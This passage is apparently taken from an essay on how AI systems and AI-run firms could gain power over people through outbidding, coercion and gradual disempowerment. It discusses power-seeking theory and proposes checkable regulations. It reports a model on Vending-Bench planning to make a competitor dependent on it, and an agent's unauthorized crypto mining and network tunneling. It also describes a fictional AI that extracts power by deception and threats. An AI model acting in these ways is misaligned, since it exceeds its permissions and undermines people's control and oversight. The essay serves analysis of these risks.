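Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how such changes could add up. Governments want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they give AI companies a separate legal and regulatory sphere. The companies can then outcompete others in acquisitions and absorb much of the energy and logistics industries. Eventually they can cut off a whole country's access to AI, which is equivalent to calling a strike against it. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. He is mainly concerned about the people who would control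 the AI, rather than AI with aims of its own.

AI-run firms could outbid people without any change in the law. If people and firms spend the same fraction of their incomes on energy and pay the same price, each group's share of the energy equals its share of total income. Suppose total income is $100, of which people earn $60, and they use 60 of the 100 units of energy produced. Then total income grows to $1,000 and energy production doubles to 200 units, but people still earn $60. Their share of income falls to 6%, so they get 12 units.

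Every seller agreed to the price, every buyer paid it, and output is ten times as large. This counts as production under all three tests, yet people have lost four fifths of their energy. They would do much better if they owned the power stations, because they would receive the firms' payments. Barnett expects people to own enough capital to live comfortably, but in this example they don't.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control of society through changes like these, without any AI deliberately seizing it. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. Losses of control can also reinforce one another, since firms can spend profits on political influence and use that influence to increase their profits. Carvalho similarly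 expects that elites who no longer depended on workers would have no incentive to support a universal basic income.

Retired people are an encouraging but limited counterexample. Many governments pay them pensions although they no longer work, but they vote, and their working children pay taxes. They therefore show only that people can be secure without jobs when the rest of society still depends on human workers.

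Households can also keep political power after becoming poorer than the firms. A legislature that answers to voters could reserve 60 units of energy for households, or tax the firms and give people the money to buy energy. Outbidding is more dangerous when the firms also lobby, because they can use their profits to remove these remedies. A government that gets nearly all its revenue from AI-run firms may find it hard to refuse them.

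### A lease on Ohio

Carvalho's essay begins with an episode of an animated series about a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a 100-year lease on Ohio, and threatens to give its knowledge to China if the government refuses. The government accepts. The yogurt later gives instructions for eliminating the national debt, and warns that the economy will collapse unless the government follows them exactly. As the yogurt expected from the beginning, the government makes mistakes and the economy collapses. The yogurt then demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue.

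The lease is a hard bargain but isn't clearly a threat, since America has no obvious right to the yogurt's knowledge and sellers are usually free to deal with another customer. The rescue is more like the drowning man's bargain, except that this boatman had suggested the swim while expecting the man to go under. If the yogurt concealed what it expected, the government's consent rests partly on deception. The 100-year lease is reversible only if somebody is strong enough to evict the tenant when it ends.

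An AI could also gain concessions without proposing anything. Suppose officials plan to inspect a firm whose AI runs the regional power grid but keep postponing the visit because they fear what the AI might do. By Nozick's definition, nobody has coerced them, since nobody has announced any consequences, whereas even Hale's property owners stated their terms. Yet fear has kept the officials from doing something they were entitled to do, and each postponement may make it harder to insist next time.

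### Asking about power directly

We could ignore how an AI gets its resources and ask how much power it gains from them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state precisely the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. He imagines agents with randomly chosen goals, equally likely to prefer any outcome, and asks what most of them would have reason to pursue.

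Suppose one road leads only to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will take the second road two times in three. In this simple sense, the second road offers more power. But if one road leads to A or B and the other to C or D, each suits half of all possible goals, and we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing what it wants. A road that leads to all four outcomes is at least as good as either of these for every possible goal.

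Tarsney similarly concludes that the claim has some truth, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. A coal mine and a newspaper each make their owner more powerful, but for different purposes. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that agents may find power useful and still not seize it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, we need to show that AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the theorems he examines do not show this, partly because some of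 them are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown rather than gaining power.

Thorstad compares people who want a monthly salary, people who would rob a bank and people who want to rule the world. He is right that very few people belong to the last group. But AI-run firms that outbid people could go from earning an income to controlling most resources without robbing anyone. Respect for property would therefore not stop them, though concern for people's welfare might.

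One model has planned something similar on a tiny scale. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 intended to become a competitor's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Selling drinks to a competitor is ordinary trade, and he might have paid less than before. The plan is troubling because he would have lost the ability to refuse, which is the subject of the fourth question.

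We need to know what people can still decide, as well as what the AI can do. An AI that builds solar panels in an empty desert becomes more powerful without necessarily reducing anyone else's power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, describes how people may lose control even though no AI is trying to gain it.

### Writing rules that somebody can check

A regulator that looked only for expropriation could wrongly approve a market that leaves people with 12 units of energy, because everyone paid for what they got. It could also waste time on thefts of processor hours that don't threaten anyone's control.

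The best defence of such a regulator is that force and fraud are comparatively easy to observe. Alibaba's firewall recorded when the suspicious traffic occurred, and the incident is listed publicly in OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). A firewall would not have flagged a firm for buying the same processors. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Two people who disagree completely about the future of AI could apply that rule and get the same count.

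A ban on acquiring "too much power" would be much harder to apply. A firm with contracts for 10% of a region's electricity wouldn't know whether it had broken the law, and an official who wanted its assets could always say it had. Bentham's argument for security applies here too.

Even petty theft can be important, because it can warn developers about an agent while they can still retrain it. An agent that takes processors without permission may lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. Gradual outbidding, by contrast, may never produce an event that alarms anyone.

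But rules about power can be specific. Competition authorities already use market shares to help judge mergers, and Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for AI. A government could limit any one firm to 10% of a region's electricity, or require every town to be able to replace its AI supplier within ninety days. Inspectors could check both without deciding who deserves what. The electricity limit would stop a single firm from dominating, but it wouldn't stop many small firms from using most of the energy between them. If a thousand firms equally shared 188 of the 200 units of energy, each would have less than 0.1% of the total, and people would still have only 12 units.
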